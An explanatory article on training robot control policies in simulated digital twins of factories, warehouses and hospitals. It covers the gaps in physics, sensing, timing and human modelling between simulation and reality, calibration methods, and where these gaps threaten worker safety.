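# Robots trained in industrial digital twins: how well they transfer to real factories, warehouses and hospitals, and where safety fails

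## Robots trained in simulation and the digital twins they are trained in

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's control program wholly or partly in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical robot. Developers of robots for factories, warehouses and hospitals increasingly work this way. The simulation is often a copy of the particular building where the robot will work, called a digital twin. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, that there are no perfect simulators, and that a control program carried over from an imperfect one may fail on the real machine or endanger people nearby. Half of the survey's twelve authors work for NVIDIA, a chip company that also supplies simulation software, so this assessment does not come from opponents of simulation. Task completion and safety need separate evidence, because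 a robot can deliver every part on time and still injure a worker, or avoid harming anyone by standing still.

### From the factory floor to the simulator and back

A manufacturer might want a robot arm to lift plastic containers off a conveyor and set them on a trolley, in an existing hall where people also walk. Siemens (2026) reported a trial of a similar job, using a wheeled humanoid robot, at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany.

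Engineers first build the scene. They specify the shapes and positions of the conveyor, trolley and containers, the arm with its joints and motors, the weight and friction of everything the arm will touch, and the cameras it will use to see the hall. Software called a simulator then computes how all of this would behave in small steps of time. At each step, a physics engine calculates the forces, including those where two surfaces meet, and moves every object, while a renderer draws the image each camera would record. The paper *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes NVIDIA's open-source framework for robot training, which combines physics and rendering with models of how motors respond to commands, sensors that report at different rates, and tools for recording data and for domain randomisation, which means training across many variants of the scene with different physics, appearance or delays.

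The next stage is to train the policy, the program that turns the arm's sensor readings into its next action. It is usually a neural network, and the two main ways to train it are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts in the simulator and receives a numerical reward, such as one point for each container that lands on the trolley and a deduction for each one dropped. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This takes a great many attempts and a reward formula that captures what the engineers want. In imitation learning, people perform the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the algorithm adjusts the network until it outputs roughly what the person did in the same situation. This requires no reward formula but takes human working hours.

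Many developers now start from a network that has already been trained. One kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue container on the lower shelf", and outputs robot actions. NVIDIA distributes a VLA called GR00T 1.7, with 3 billion parameters, and publishes a walkthrough of how to adapt it. In the walkthrough, a simulated humanoid standing at a shelf must move an apple onto a plate. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset steers the robot through the task. The team recorded 400 of these demonstrations over several sessions, then trained the model further on them. During recording, separate control software keeps the robot balanced and converts the operator's movements into target positions for the joints, which the policy learns to reproduce. Different control software would have turned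 the same human movements into different training data, so the choice of software affects what the policy learns.

Engineers then test the trained policy in the simulated scene. The test has to be closed-loop, with each action changing the scene and therefore the next sensor reading, because a small error early in a lift can grow into a dropped container. For the container arm, they would vary starting positions, loads and lighting over many runs, and count deliveries and collisions. Siemens exposes robots in its virtual factories to thousands or millions of variations in light, object position, speed and human movement, according to *Como a Siemens usa fábricas virtuais para treinar robôs a assumir postos* (Exame, 2026), an interview with Daniel Scuzzarello, who runs Siemens's industrial software business in South America.

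The policy then moves to a computer on the real arm. If it runs there with no further training, the transfer is zero-shot. Scuzzarello told Exame that the system still has to pass tests on real equipment under controlled conditions, within set safety limits and with human supervision where necessary. Engineers add failures and surprises from those tests, and later from daily operation, to the simulation. If containers arrive wet on rainy mornings and slip, for example, they add slippery containers to the scene, retrain the policy and test it again. Scuzzarello, who sells this technology, acknowledged that no reliable method can guarantee that a simulation will cover every situation on a real factory floor. He claims only that the technology helps developers find more of the failures before installation.

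### Models, shadows and twins

Manufacturing researchers sort the simulations called "digital twins" by how data moves between the simulation and the place it depicts. A digital model has no automatic link to that place. Somebody measures the hall and enters the layout by hand, and if a conveyor later shifts by 20 centimetres, the model stays the same until somebody edits it. Sensors and control systems in the plant update a digital shadow automatically, but a person has to transfer anything from the simulation back to the plant. A digital twin in the strict sense exchanges data automatically in both directions, so a change made in the software also changes the machinery.

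Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, seems to have something close to the strict kind of digital twin. Sigma Huang, who works on application development there, described to TechTarget (2026) a virtual factory that synchronises data with the real one in real time and lets staff monitor it and control its parameters remotely.

Much of what industry calls a digital twin is only a model. The clearest case is virtual commissioning, in which engineers test a production line's control software on a simulated line before they install the equipment. NVIDIA (2026) calls the simulations that robot makers use for this purpose "digital twins", but a line that has not been built cannot send data to its simulation. The scene in NVIDIA's apple exercise is even less like a twin, because its developers assembled it from a library of ready-made objects and it does not represent any particular workplace.

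For training a policy, the flow of data from plant to simulation matters most, and a digital shadow has this as much as a full twin does. Without it, a simulation that was accurate when engineers finished it can become less accurate as shelves are rearranged and gripper pads wear down, while the simulated test results stay just as good. The flow from simulation to plant is useful for running the plant, but it also allows a software error to reach a moving machine.

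### Two gaps

People often confuse two quantities that describe how far simulation and reality differ. Aljalbout and colleagues separate them using the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of decision-making under incomplete information.

At each moment the robot and its surroundings are in a state *s*, which includes the angles of the arm's joints, the container's weight, and the positions of the container and anyone nearby. The policy receives only an observation *z* of this state, such as a camera image and joint readings, and chooses an action *a* based on its observations so far. The transition dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′. The observation model O(z | s) gives the probability that the sensors produce *z* when the state is *s*.

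A simulator has its own versions of both, T_sim and O_sim, where the factory has T_real and O_real. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, and its main components are a gap in dynamics and a gap in perception:

G_dyn = average of D( T_sim(· | s, a), T_real(· | s, a) ) over the states and actions that occur in reality

G_perc = average of D( O_sim(· | s), O_real(· | s) ) over the states that occur in reality

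Here D is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Because the gap is an average, it can be small even when the simulator is badly wrong about rare events that matter for safety, such as a person grabbing a container out of the gripper.

The performance gap concerns one policy, written π. Let J(π) be the reward that the policy collects over a run, on average, with later rewards counting somewhat less than early ones. Then

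G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

If the reward is 1 for a delivered container and 0 otherwise, with no discount for delay, J is the success rate. A policy that delivers 96% of containers in simulation and 81% in the hall would have a performance gap of 0.15.

A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap. For example, the arm might have to hold a 5-kilogram container, which weighs about 49 newtons, between two fingers by friction alone. Two fingers that each press with force N can hold up to 2μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction. In the simulator, μ is 0.5, so 49 newtons per finger is just enough. The real containers are dusty, so μ is 0.3 and each finger needs about 82 newtons. A policy that presses with 60 newtons per finger holds every container in simulation and drops every one in the hall, which is the largest possible performance gap. A policy that presses with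 100 newtons succeeds in both places, so its performance gap is zero, although the error in the simulated friction is the same. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude more generally that developers cannot reproduce reality exactly and do not have to, because transfer can succeed whenever the policy is robust to the differences.

They then define the aim of sim-to-real transfer as making the performance gap as small as possible. Taken literally, that would be a poor aim, because an arm that never moves scores zero in both simulation and the factory, so its performance gap is also zero. The gap is useful only when read together with J_real.

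It also does not measure anything the reward leaves out. The policy with the firm grip presses with 100 newtons on whatever is between its fingers. If that is someone's hand, a reward that counts only delivered containers does not change. Safety therefore needs separate measures. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the robot breaks a stated safety condition, such as a limit on contact force, whether or not it completes the task. A safe success is a run that completes the task without breaking any stated condition. The violation rate and the share of safe successes can each differ between simulation and reality by more than the success rate does, so the success rate alone does not show how well safety transfers.

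### Why developers train in simulation

Physical robots are expensive, and training on them is slow. Huang told TechTarget that a laboratory may have only five robots, whereas Foxconn can set perhaps 5,000 or 10,000 to work on one task in simulation. Even at real-time speed, 5,000 simulated arms would gather as much data in one hour as a single arm gathers in 208 days without a break, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated robots can also run faster than real time. They add that a simulated trial can be repeated exactly, so engineers can compare two policies under identical conditions, which no real workplace allows.

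The other reason to train in simulation is to avoid danger. In the container hall, engineers can have a simulated worker step into the arm's path ten thousand times without anyone getting hurt. TechTarget reported that Rev Lebaredian, who heads simulation technology at NVIDIA, said at a company conference in March 2026 that gathering all the necessary information in the physical world would cost too much or be too dangerous. The argument holds for the practice itself, but what the policy learns depends on how closely the simulated worker resembles a real one.

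These reasons stem from a shortage of data. Developers of language models could draw on vast amounts of existing text, but nobody has recorded robot actions on a comparable scale. NVIDIA's commercial strategy is to sell the computing power that can generate simulated experience, as The Decoder (2026) described in its headline, *Nvidia wants to swap robotics' data problem for a compute problem*.

Simulation has only partly replaced real-world training data so far. NVIDIA trained GR00T 1.7 on about 32,000 hours of real demonstrations and first-person human video and about 8,000 hours of simulation, so four fifths of the data was real. Its successor, GR00T 2, which NVIDIA introduced in November 2026, also draws on 100,000 hours of first-person human recordings, according to Docca (2026) in *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on the company's blog. At the Technical University of Munich, about 100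 robots are learning industrial and logistics work through human demonstration and remote control as well as simulation, Ilina (2026) reported in *Gamer, Handwerker, Ingenieure*. Exame counts more than 70 "robot schools" in China, another alternative that takes more labour than simulation.

### The tools in 2026

NVIDIA released its simulation software Isaac Lab 3.0 in early access in March 2026 and made it generally available on 21 October, when it also published more than 2,000 ready-to-simulate models of robots and factory equipment, as NDTV Profit (2026) reported. Users can choose between the older PhysX physics engine and the open-source Newton. Newton can simulate cables, cloth and other soft or flexible objects, which matters for assembly work. NVIDIA says that most physics engines sacrifice speed for realism and that it designed Newton to provide both.

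Docca's vendor measured up to 2.5 times the training throughput of the previous version on a test in which a robot hand manipulates objects using camera images. The test compares the new framework running on a new engine with the old framework running on an old engine, and it does not measure whether the resulting policies work better on real robots. Software agents have also begun to take over building scenes. A company called MicroAGI uses them to create and calibrate the simulations in which it trains an arm to swap network cables.

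Company announcements suggest that adoption is broad. In March, NVIDIA announced that FANUC, ABB Robotics, YASKAWA and KUKA, four of the largest makers of industrial robots, were building its simulation software into their commissioning tools. The same announcement listed the surgical-robot makers CMR Surgical and Medtronic among the companies developing products on NVIDIA's technology. The four industrial firms have more than 2 million robots installed worldwide, but that figure counts all their robots, not just those running a policy trained in simulation. In October, NDTV Profit still described ABB and KUKA as adding the software. Customers can be more reserved. Claudia Blanco of the energy company GE Vernova, which wants robots to maintain its wind farms, told TechTarget that her company was "in the baby steps" of using digital twins to make such deployments work.

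## Where simulated physics, sensors and people differ from real ones

A physics simulator computes a scene in a loop. On each pass, it reads the policy's latest action, converts it into joint torques using a model of the motors, finds the surfaces that touch, calculates the forces between them, advances every object by a small time step, and renders what the sensors would report. In a real factory, all of this happens continuously and at once. Every stage simplifies something, and Aljalbout and colleagues catalogue these simplifications and the problems they tend to cause in real robots. Their catalogue mostly describes what goes wrong with the robot, so readers must usually infer the danger to someone standing nearby from how the robot would move.

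### Motors and delay

A policy rarely controls motor currents directly. In *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026), the policy gives a real arm a new target 15 times a second, and a separate controller runs 1,000 times a second to follow it. In most simulators, the motors then deliver exactly the requested torque immediately. Real motors take time to respond, their gears have backlash (slight free play when the direction reverses), and very small commands may produce no movement. Aljalbout and colleagues add that manufacturers' firmware often contains filters and rate limits that users cannot inspect, so the motor may receive a different command from the one the policy sent. A policy trained on ideal motors can overshoot, lag or shake on real ones.

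Very short delays mostly affect precision. The electronics that drive a motor add a few hundred microseconds, and an arm moving at 0.5 m/s covers only 0.15 mm in 300 microseconds. A robot guided by cameras also has to wait for the image to arrive and for a neural network to process it. With a total delay of 100 milliseconds, the same arm travels 50 mm before it starts to react to anything new in the scene. If a worker is reaching towards the gripper at 1.5 m/s, the hand covers another 150 mm in that time. The two are then 200 mm closer than in a simulation without the delay, which can turn a simulated near miss into a real collision. The arm also needs a further 63 mm to stop if it brakes at 2 m/s².

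Smoothing adds delay too. Ma and colleagues smooth their force readings by giving each new one a weight of a quarter, which makes the smoothed signal lag by three updates on average. If the filter updates at the policy's rate of 15 times a second, the lag is 0.2 seconds. They trained the policy with the same filter, so it had learned to handle this lag. It would not have trained with the lag from a filter added only on site.

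Batteries cause errors that develop more slowly. A motor's maximum torque depends on its supply voltage, and battery voltage drops under load, with age and with changes in temperature. Simulators rarely model this. A humanoid carrying a container might recover from a stumble in every simulated run but fall in the real facility at the end of a shift, when its motors can no longer produce enough torque for a quick step.

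### Finding the contacts

The simulator next calculates where objects touch. For each pair of nearby objects, it needs the distance between their surfaces (negative if they overlap), a point on each surface, and the direction in which the two should push apart (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026, *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*). Most robot simulators treat the objects as perfectly rigid, so a simulated fingertip touches a container at a handful of points. A real rubber fingertip flattens against the container and grips it over an area. Real robot arms also bend and vibrate under load.

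Developers also simplify shapes, because comparing detailed surfaces is slow. The widely used physics engine MuJoCo normally replaces each object with its convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows or holes that encloses it. An open container therefore becomes a solid block, and a plate with a hole becomes a plate without one. Developers get round this by cutting the object into convex pieces, but automatic cutting software can leave parts of the wall sticking into the hole. In *Blind Precise Assembly*, Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026) dropped a simulated peg, perfectly centred and upright, over a 16 mm hole. With all three automatic methods they compared, at default settings, the peg stopped on the rim or jammed. It fell cleanly through a hole they had built from exact pieces.

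In that test the simulation was harder than reality, but missing geometry makes a simulation easier, which is more dangerous. If the model of the hall leaves out a bracket or a hanging cable, the simulated arm can swing through the space that object occupies in the real hall, and the real arm will hit it on the same path.

Even when object shapes are modeled well, a simulator can generate incorrect contact points, and better force calculations cannot correct them. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison by Erleben of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which gave correct results in every test.

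### Calculating the forces

Real contact forces arise from atoms repelling each other and from microscopic bumps that catch and deform. Nobody can simulate that for a whole robot, so contact models reproduce only the visible effects: solid surfaces do not pass through each other, and friction resists sliding. The usual condition for contact is

g ≥ 0, f_n ≥ 0, g · f_n = 0

where g is the gap between two surfaces and f_n is the force pushing them apart. The product has to be zero because surfaces with a gap between them exert no force on each other. For friction, most engines start from Coulomb's law:

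|f_t| ≤ μ f_n

Here f_t is the force along the surface and μ is the coefficient of friction. All the forces that the contact can exert, drawn as arrows from a single point, fill a cone that is wider for surfaces with more grip. An object stays put as long as the force needed to hold it lies inside this friction cone. Otherwise it slides, and friction opposes the sliding.

These rules are hard to compute because a contact can switch abruptly between sticking, sliding and separating, and each contact affects the others. Engines therefore use approximations. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) found that some common ones can severely widen the reality gap. One replaces the cone with a pyramid, which makes friction depend on direction. In a four-sided pyramid that fits inside the cone, friction along the diagonals is only 71% of what it should be, so a container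 might stay on a shelf when pushed straight back but slide off when pushed at an angle.

The MuJoCo simulator softens contact, so objects sink into each other slightly. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that this is harmless in many tasks and can model a rubber fingertip better than rigid contact would. In a tight fit, however, a simulated part can slide into place where the real one would bind.

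Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, simulated a peg 50 mm across entering a hole with 0.1 mm of clearance and measured how far the two parts overlapped. In MuJoCo, the overlap averaged 1.35 mm, more than 13 times the clearance. They attributed this partly to softened contacts and partly to contact points that the engine failed to find. In NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, the overlap averaged about 0.02 mm, but the insertion failed when they reduced the clearance to 0.05 mm. A block on a slope with just enough friction to hold it crept downhill in MuJoCo. When each block in a stack weighed 100 times as much as the one below, the stack wobbled in MuJoCo and became unstable in Isaac Sim. Lee and colleagues were promoting their own engine, which did better in most of these tests, and they did not check any results against real parts.

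A simulation can also get the motion right but the forces wrong. For example, many ways of dividing a rigid table's weight among its four legs would keep it still. Le Lidec and colleagues point out that robots often have so many contacts that their motion doesn't determine the force at each one. The computed forces then depend partly on the solver, the method used to calculate them. This is a problem for testing contact-force limits in simulation, because the computed force on a hand caught between several surfaces may depend on which solver is used.

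Errors in simulated contact typically cause slips, jams and failed manoeuvres on real robots. Some policies in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learned to turn a peg by pushing it against the back of the hole, which often failed on the real robot because contact differed slightly from the simulation. If a part jams and the robot keeps pushing, the force rises.

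### Time steps and tight fits

With the forces known, the simulator updates the motion of every object:

new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × Δt

new position = old position + new velocity × Δt

Δt is the time step. Small errors in these updates can accumulate over a long task, but the larger problem in assembly is how far objects move between contact checks.

*Factory* (2022), which introduced much of the method now used to simulate assembly, uses a baseline time step of 1/60 of a second. A part moving at 0.25 m/s travels 4.2 mm in that time, more than 200 times the 0.02 mm clearance of the tightest fit that Ma and colleagues tested on a real robot. This matters most when the part is moving sideways towards the wall of the hole. It can be clear of the wall at one step and several millimetres inside it at the next. The physics engine then has to push it back out, sometimes with a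 jolt that no real part would receive. Engines reduce the problem by also detecting surfaces that are close but not yet touching. Le Lidec and colleagues say that simulators of this type still cannot avoid some overlap without extra position corrections, which usually take too much computation for robotics.

Engineers can divide each step into substeps. The part moves 2.1 mm per step at 1/120 of a second, the setting in *Emergent Dexterity*, and 0.52 mm per substep with eight substeps per sixtieth of a second. Limiting the movement to 0.02 mm would take 12,500 steps per simulated second. Slowing the part down near the hole takes much less computation. At 5 mm/s, four substeps per sixtieth of a second keep the movement to about 0.02 mm. According to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021), contact models that act like stiff springs also need short steps because their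 forces change so steeply with overlap that a long step gives unreliable results.

Finer contact geometry also helps. *Factory* stores each object as a three-dimensional grid of distances to its surface, called a signed distance field, usually with at least 256 cells along each side. The engine can then quickly look up how far a point lies inside an object and which way is out. A detailed nut and bolt produced about 16,000 contacts, which the software cut to about 300 by grouping those that were close together and faced the same way. This reduction allowed the use of a solver that needed one substep and 16 rounds of calculation instead of eight substeps and 64 rounds. The software could then simulate 1,024 nuts and bolts in real time on one graphics processor. Earlier assembly simulations had typically used clearances of 0.5 to 10 mm, whereas *Factory* simulated a 4 mm peg with a realistic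 clearance of 0.104 mm.

The grid also limits accuracy. If 256 cells span a part 50 mm wide, each cell is about 0.2 mm across, ten times the tightest clearance. The engine estimates the values in between, which works well on flat surfaces but blurs sharp edges. Bronars and colleagues found that MuJoCo's version of the technique rounded off the rim of the hole.

Policies trained in simulation can still transfer successfully. Ma and colleagues trained theirs in an environment based on *Factory*. With force sensing and varied training conditions, the real arm inserted round and hexagonal pegs with 0.02 mm of clearance in all 20 trials of each shape.

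### Sensors

The last stage of the loop produces the policy's sensor input. Modern rendering can make camera images look very realistic, but simulators built for speed still leave out effects such as lens flare and the distortion from recording a moving scene line by line.

Depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view, are probably a greater safety concern. A simulator takes the distances directly from its three-dimensional model, so every pixel has a value, usually a correct one. Real depth cameras often return no reading for shiny or transparent surfaces, and ambient light can interfere with them. In the container hall, a clear plastic lid or a polished trolley rail could leave a gap in the depth image. If the software treats the gap as empty space, the arm may hit the object. If it treats the gap as an obstacle, the arm will stop unnecessarily, which reduces output but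 is much safer.

Simulators have a similar weakness with lidar scanners, which measure distance with laser light and guide many mobile robots. They only approximate how the amount of returning light varies with the material and the angle at which the beam hits it, and how the beam spreads with distance. A dark trouser leg or slanted metal panel that is easy to detect in simulation might be much harder for the real scanner to detect.

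Simulated noise also tends to be too simple. Many simulators add random errors from a bell curve (Gaussian noise) with a fixed spread, and often draw a new error for every reading. Real errors vary with temperature, lighting, distance and movement, and an error in one reading often persists into the next. This affects how much a policy can gain by combining readings. If n readings each have a standard deviation σ, and any two have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

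σ √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If a sensor locates a hand to within 10 mm, averaging 25 independent readings reduces the error to 2 mm. If the readings' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the averaged error is still 7.2 mm. A policy trained on independent noise could therefore learn to pass closer to the hand than the real sensor's accuracy justifies. Ma and colleagues allowed for this in their task by adding an offset to the hole's position that stayed constant throughout each run, as well as noise that changed at every step.

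### Lost messages and protective stops

Communication inside a simulator is nearly perfect, but at a real site messages can arrive late or not at all. Many robots respond to a long interruption by slowing gradually to a stop, a behaviour that Aljalbout and colleagues say simulators almost never include. Simulators also often lack the virtual walls that keep a real robot out of certain areas.

These mechanisms protect people, but they also put the robot in situations its policy was not trained for. For example, someone might park the trolley on the far side of a virtual wall. The arm stops at the wall, but the policy keeps moving the arm's target towards the trolley. Depending on the controller, the arm could then lurch forward when an operator switches the wall off. Sudden stops can also shake a container out of the gripper, and a humanoid that loses power may fall on somebody. Developers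 should add the stops to the simulation so that the policy learns to handle them. Removing them from the plant would also bring the two closer together, but it would put people at greater risk.

### People

Simulated people are much cruder than simulated machines. Aljalbout and colleagues write that developers typically reduce them to agents with predefined movements and a few basic reactions, because human behaviour depends on context and is often irrational. A simulated worker might walk along a marked path at a steady 1.2 m/s and step aside whenever a robot arm comes near. Real workers take shortcuts when they are late, walk backwards while pulling a cart, and reach into the gripper to free a stuck container.

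This affects how much time the robot has to react. If the arm starts to slow down when a person is 1.5 metres away, someone walking at 1.2 m/s reaches it in 1.25 seconds, and someone hurrying at 2 m/s in 0.75 seconds. A hand that appears from behind a stack of containers 0.3 metres away, moving at 1.5 m/s, reaches it in 0.2 seconds, and a 100-millisecond delay uses up half of that time.

Developers can easily vary how fast simulated people move, but it is harder to represent what people intend and how they respond to the robot. If every simulated worker steps aside, a policy can earn more reward by carrying on and letting the worker give way. A real worker who is wearing ear protection and looking at a label may not step aside. Aljalbout and colleagues list this problem, in which a policy exploits wrong assumptions about human behaviour.

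People also change their behaviour once the robot is there. Someone who has seen it stop a hundred times may stand closer to it than they did on the first day, and recordings from before it arrived cannot show this. Engineers can check simulated friction by pulling a real container across a plate, but they cannot check a simulated person by asking workers to stumble into a moving arm, so the most dangerous behaviour is the hardest to get data on.

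### Wear and temperature

Machines change after engineers have modelled them. Wear alters stiffness, backlash and vibration, and temperature affects motors, sensors and batteries. Simulators typically omit these changes. The grip of 100 newtons per finger that held even the dusty 5-kilogram containers works only while the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.245. New pads have friction well above that minimum, but if they wear smooth, the same policy will eventually start to drop containers.

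A live data link helps only with what the plant measures. Sensors that track positions and joint angles would not register a worn pad until containers began to slip. A worn brake would also go unnoticed at first, because it lengthens the stopping distance without changing the robot's normal movements.

### Which errors cost output and which can injure

Aljalbout and colleagues do not rank the causes in their catalogue or give injury figures, so a ranking by danger has to be inferred from how close the robot comes to people, how fast it moves and how hard it can press.

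On that basis, wrong assumptions about people probably rank first, because they can determine whether the robot slows down at all. Delays and missing sensor data rank next, because they can leave a robot with a sensible policy too close to someone or make it react too late. Protective stops that were absent from training rank about the same as these if they can lead to sudden movements or falls.

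Errors in simulating friction, wear and battery power usually lead only to a failed delivery, but they can lead to injuries if the load is heavy or the robot has to balance. A 5-kilogram container that falls one metre lands at 4.4 m/s and could injure someone whose foot is underneath.

Errors in simulating the physics of tight fits mainly reduce output. *Emergent Dexterity* reports failures on real robots, and Ma and colleagues saw real pegs miss the hole or tilt when the policy had no force sensing. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reach to Insert*, warn that slight misalignment can cause excessive force as well as jamming. In the trials by Ma and colleagues, the peak force averaged only about 3 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 grams, even when the hole positions given to the arm were wrong by up to 3 mm. However, that arm was designed to yield on contact. A stiff industrial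 arm could press much harder on a jammed part, or on the fingers of someone trying to free it.

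## Calibrating the twin and training for the errors that remain

Developers make the simulation match reality more closely, and they train the policy to tolerate the errors that remain. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend doing both, in that order, then testing the policy on the real robot, correcting the simulation and retraining. Calibration comes first because it shows developers how much error the policy will probably have to tolerate.

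### System identification

System identification means estimating a simulator's physical parameters from measurements on the real system. Engineers send the robot a series of commands and record how it moves. They then start the simulator in the same state, replay the same commands and compare the two recordings. An optimisation program adjusts parameters such as friction, mass or motor delay and repeats the replay until the recordings match as closely as possible. Finally, the engineers test the simulator against a recording that the program has not used, because a simulator with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any single recording and still get the next one wrong.

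One common measure of the mismatch is the offline replay error:

E_replay = average over all time steps of | s_sim − s_real |²

Here s_sim and s_real are the simulated and real states at the same moment. The simulator receives the recorded commands regardless of its state, so no policy can mask errors by correcting them along the way.

For a single parameter, engineers can do the calculation by hand. Suppose the container arm ends each delivery by letting the container slide a short way along a shelf. To measure the friction, engineers release a block of the same plastic at 0.5 m/s, and it stops after 42.5 mm. Friction slows the block at a rate of μg, so

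μ = v² / (2gd) = 0.5² / (2 × 9.81 × 0.0425) = 0.30

A twin with a friction coefficient of 0.40 predicts that the block will stop after 32 mm. In the replay, this prediction is off by more than 10 mm, and changing the coefficient to 0.30 removes the error.

The friction estimate depends on careful measurement of speed and slope. If the block really left at 0.55 m/s, the same stopping distance would mean a coefficient of 0.36. If the shelf sloped down by one degree in the direction of travel, the coefficient would be about 0.32. The block's weight cancels out of the equation, so the test can't measure it. A twin with the wrong weight would pass, and the error would show only when the arm lifted something. Engineers therefore need tests that cover every parameter the policy depends on.

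A whole robot has many such parameters. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, calibrated a simulated two-armed robot and checked it against a 32.65-second recording not used in the calibration. The typical error in joint angle ranged from 0.006 to 0.035 radians, depending on the joint, and the typical error in torque from 0.7 to 4.0 newton-metres. If a shoulder joint were off by 0.035 radians, a hand 0.7 metres away would be about 25 mm out of place. An error of that size might be acceptable for putting containers on a trolley, but it is far too large for tight assembly. Yang and colleagues estimated the real torques from motor currents, so part of the torque error may come from the measurement.

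Calibrated values can also depend on the simulator. Each simulator approximates contact differently, and a friction coefficient that gives the right motion in one may partly compensate for that simulator's other errors. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Apptronik, which makes humanoid robots, results from one simulator may not carry over exactly to another, and that repeating the measurements is so expensive that teams tend to stay with the simulator they calibrated first.

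### Learned residual models

Adjusting parameters works only if the simulator's equations can describe the real behavior. Suppose the engineers release the block again at 1 m/s. With a coefficient of 0.30, the twin predicts a slide of 170 mm, but the block stops after 150 mm. A coefficient of 0.34 would fit this test but no longer fit the slower one. If both measurements are sound, the friction depends on speed, and a simulator with a single coefficient cannot match both.

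Developers can then keep the simulator and train a neural network to predict its errors. The combined prediction is

next state = f_sim(s, a) + r(s, a)

where f_sim is the simulator's prediction for state *s* and action *a*, and r is the correction. The network learns r, called the residual, from differences between simulated and real recordings. For the block, it would learn to shorten the fast slides and leave the slow ones alone.

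Aljalbout and colleagues list residual models for the aerodynamic forces on fast drones, for unmodelled flexing and friction, and for a soft arm driven by air pressure. One research group made the correction random because the outcome of a contact is uncertain. Others correct the commands instead of the predicted states, using a network that converts each action chosen in simulation into the action that would produce the same movement on the real robot. The survey gives no figures for how much any of these corrections improved success on real robots.

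A residual model's accuracy also depends on the recordings used to train it. Recordings of slides at up to 1 m/s provide little basis for correcting one at 2 m/s. Developers have many recordings of normal work but very few of falls or collisions with people, so the corrections are probably least reliable in the situations that matter most for safety.

### Reconstructing the scene from video

If the hall already exists, engineers can build its twin from photographs or video instead of drawing it by hand. Reconstruction software combines views from many positions to work out the scene's shapes and render it from new angles. Gaussian splatting, a popular technique, represents a scene as a very large number of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs, and its images can look almost like photographs.

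The blobs have no weight or solid surface, so engineers still have to add collision shapes, physical properties, and moving parts such as doors and drawers. Software can now infer from video how a door or drawer moves, but Aljalbout and colleagues write that a considerable gap to the real world remains.

Realistic images alone can help a policy trained in simulation work fairly well on real hardware. *Physical AI* cites experiments with SplatSim, which uses Gaussian splatting to render simulated scenes. Policies trained entirely on its images succeeded in 86.25% of real-world attempts with no further training, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

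Physical properties matter a great deal for tasks that involve pressing and rubbing. *High-Fidelity Simulated Data Generation for Real-World Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation Learning* (2025) describes a system that reconstructs scenes with Gaussian splatting and uses an AI model to estimate the objects' physical properties. When the developers replaced the estimates with implausible default values, real-world success fell from 85% to 51% at wiping a surface and from 69% to 54% at picking up and placing deformable objects.

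Soft grippers are hard to reproduce even in widely used software. In *PhyVisGen* (2026), researchers filmed a real soft gripper handling a beaker, a flask and a dish, and compared its outline with that of a simulated gripper making the same movements. In NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, the overlap between the two outlines averaged less than 60% of the total area they covered. The researchers were presenting a competing simulator, but the mismatch matters for laboratories and hospitals, where robots may need soft grippers to handle fragile things, because a gripper that bends differently from its simulated copy will also press differently.

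### What vendors' accuracy figures measure

Robot manufacturers have an advantage in building twins because they have the software that controls the real motors. ABB's RobotStudio HyperReality simulation runs the same firmware as the company's physical controllers and adds realistic images from NVIDIA's Omniverse. FANUC similarly connects its ROBOGUIDE software to Isaac Sim. Running the real firmware reproduces the filters and rate limits that outside developers cannot inspect.

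ABB's *Closing the ‘Sim-to-Real’ gap* claims a simulation accuracy of about 99% for the robot's paths, acceleration and cycle times. The article's list of benefits describes this as a 99% correlation between simulated and real robot behaviour. ABB's product page makes a broader claim of "up to 99% accuracy from virtual training to deployment".

ABB's explanation of that last phrase concerns how the arm moves, and includes no test procedure or count of dropped, jammed or misplaced parts. It does not support a buyer's reading that a policy which works in simulation will work 99% of the time in the plant. Correlation is also a weaker claim than accuracy. If the real arm always stopped 10 mm to the left of the simulated one, the two sets of positions would correlate perfectly.

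ABB says that calibrating the geometric model of each arm reduces positioning errors from 8–15 mm to about 0.5 mm, which is still 25 times the 0.02 mm clearance of the tightest fit that Ma and colleagues tested. These figures also cover only the arm's own error. If a container arrives crooked on the conveyor, a perfectly positioned gripper will still close in the wrong place.

### Keeping the twin up to date

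A twin goes out of date when gripper pads wear, a maintenance crew bolts a shelf back 20 mm from where it was, or a supplier changes the plastic in its containers.

Engineers can detect this drift by regularly repeating the calibration tests. Suppose the block normally stops after 40 to 45 mm. One slide of 47 mm could be chance, but a run of them suggests the friction coefficient has dropped to about 0.27. At 51 mm, it is down to 0.25. Engineers can also replay recordings from daily work in the twin and check whether the replay error has risen since the last calibration.

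The success rate is a poor warning signal, particularly for a tolerant policy. The arm with the 100-newton grip would keep delivering every container until its pads were too smooth to hold one.

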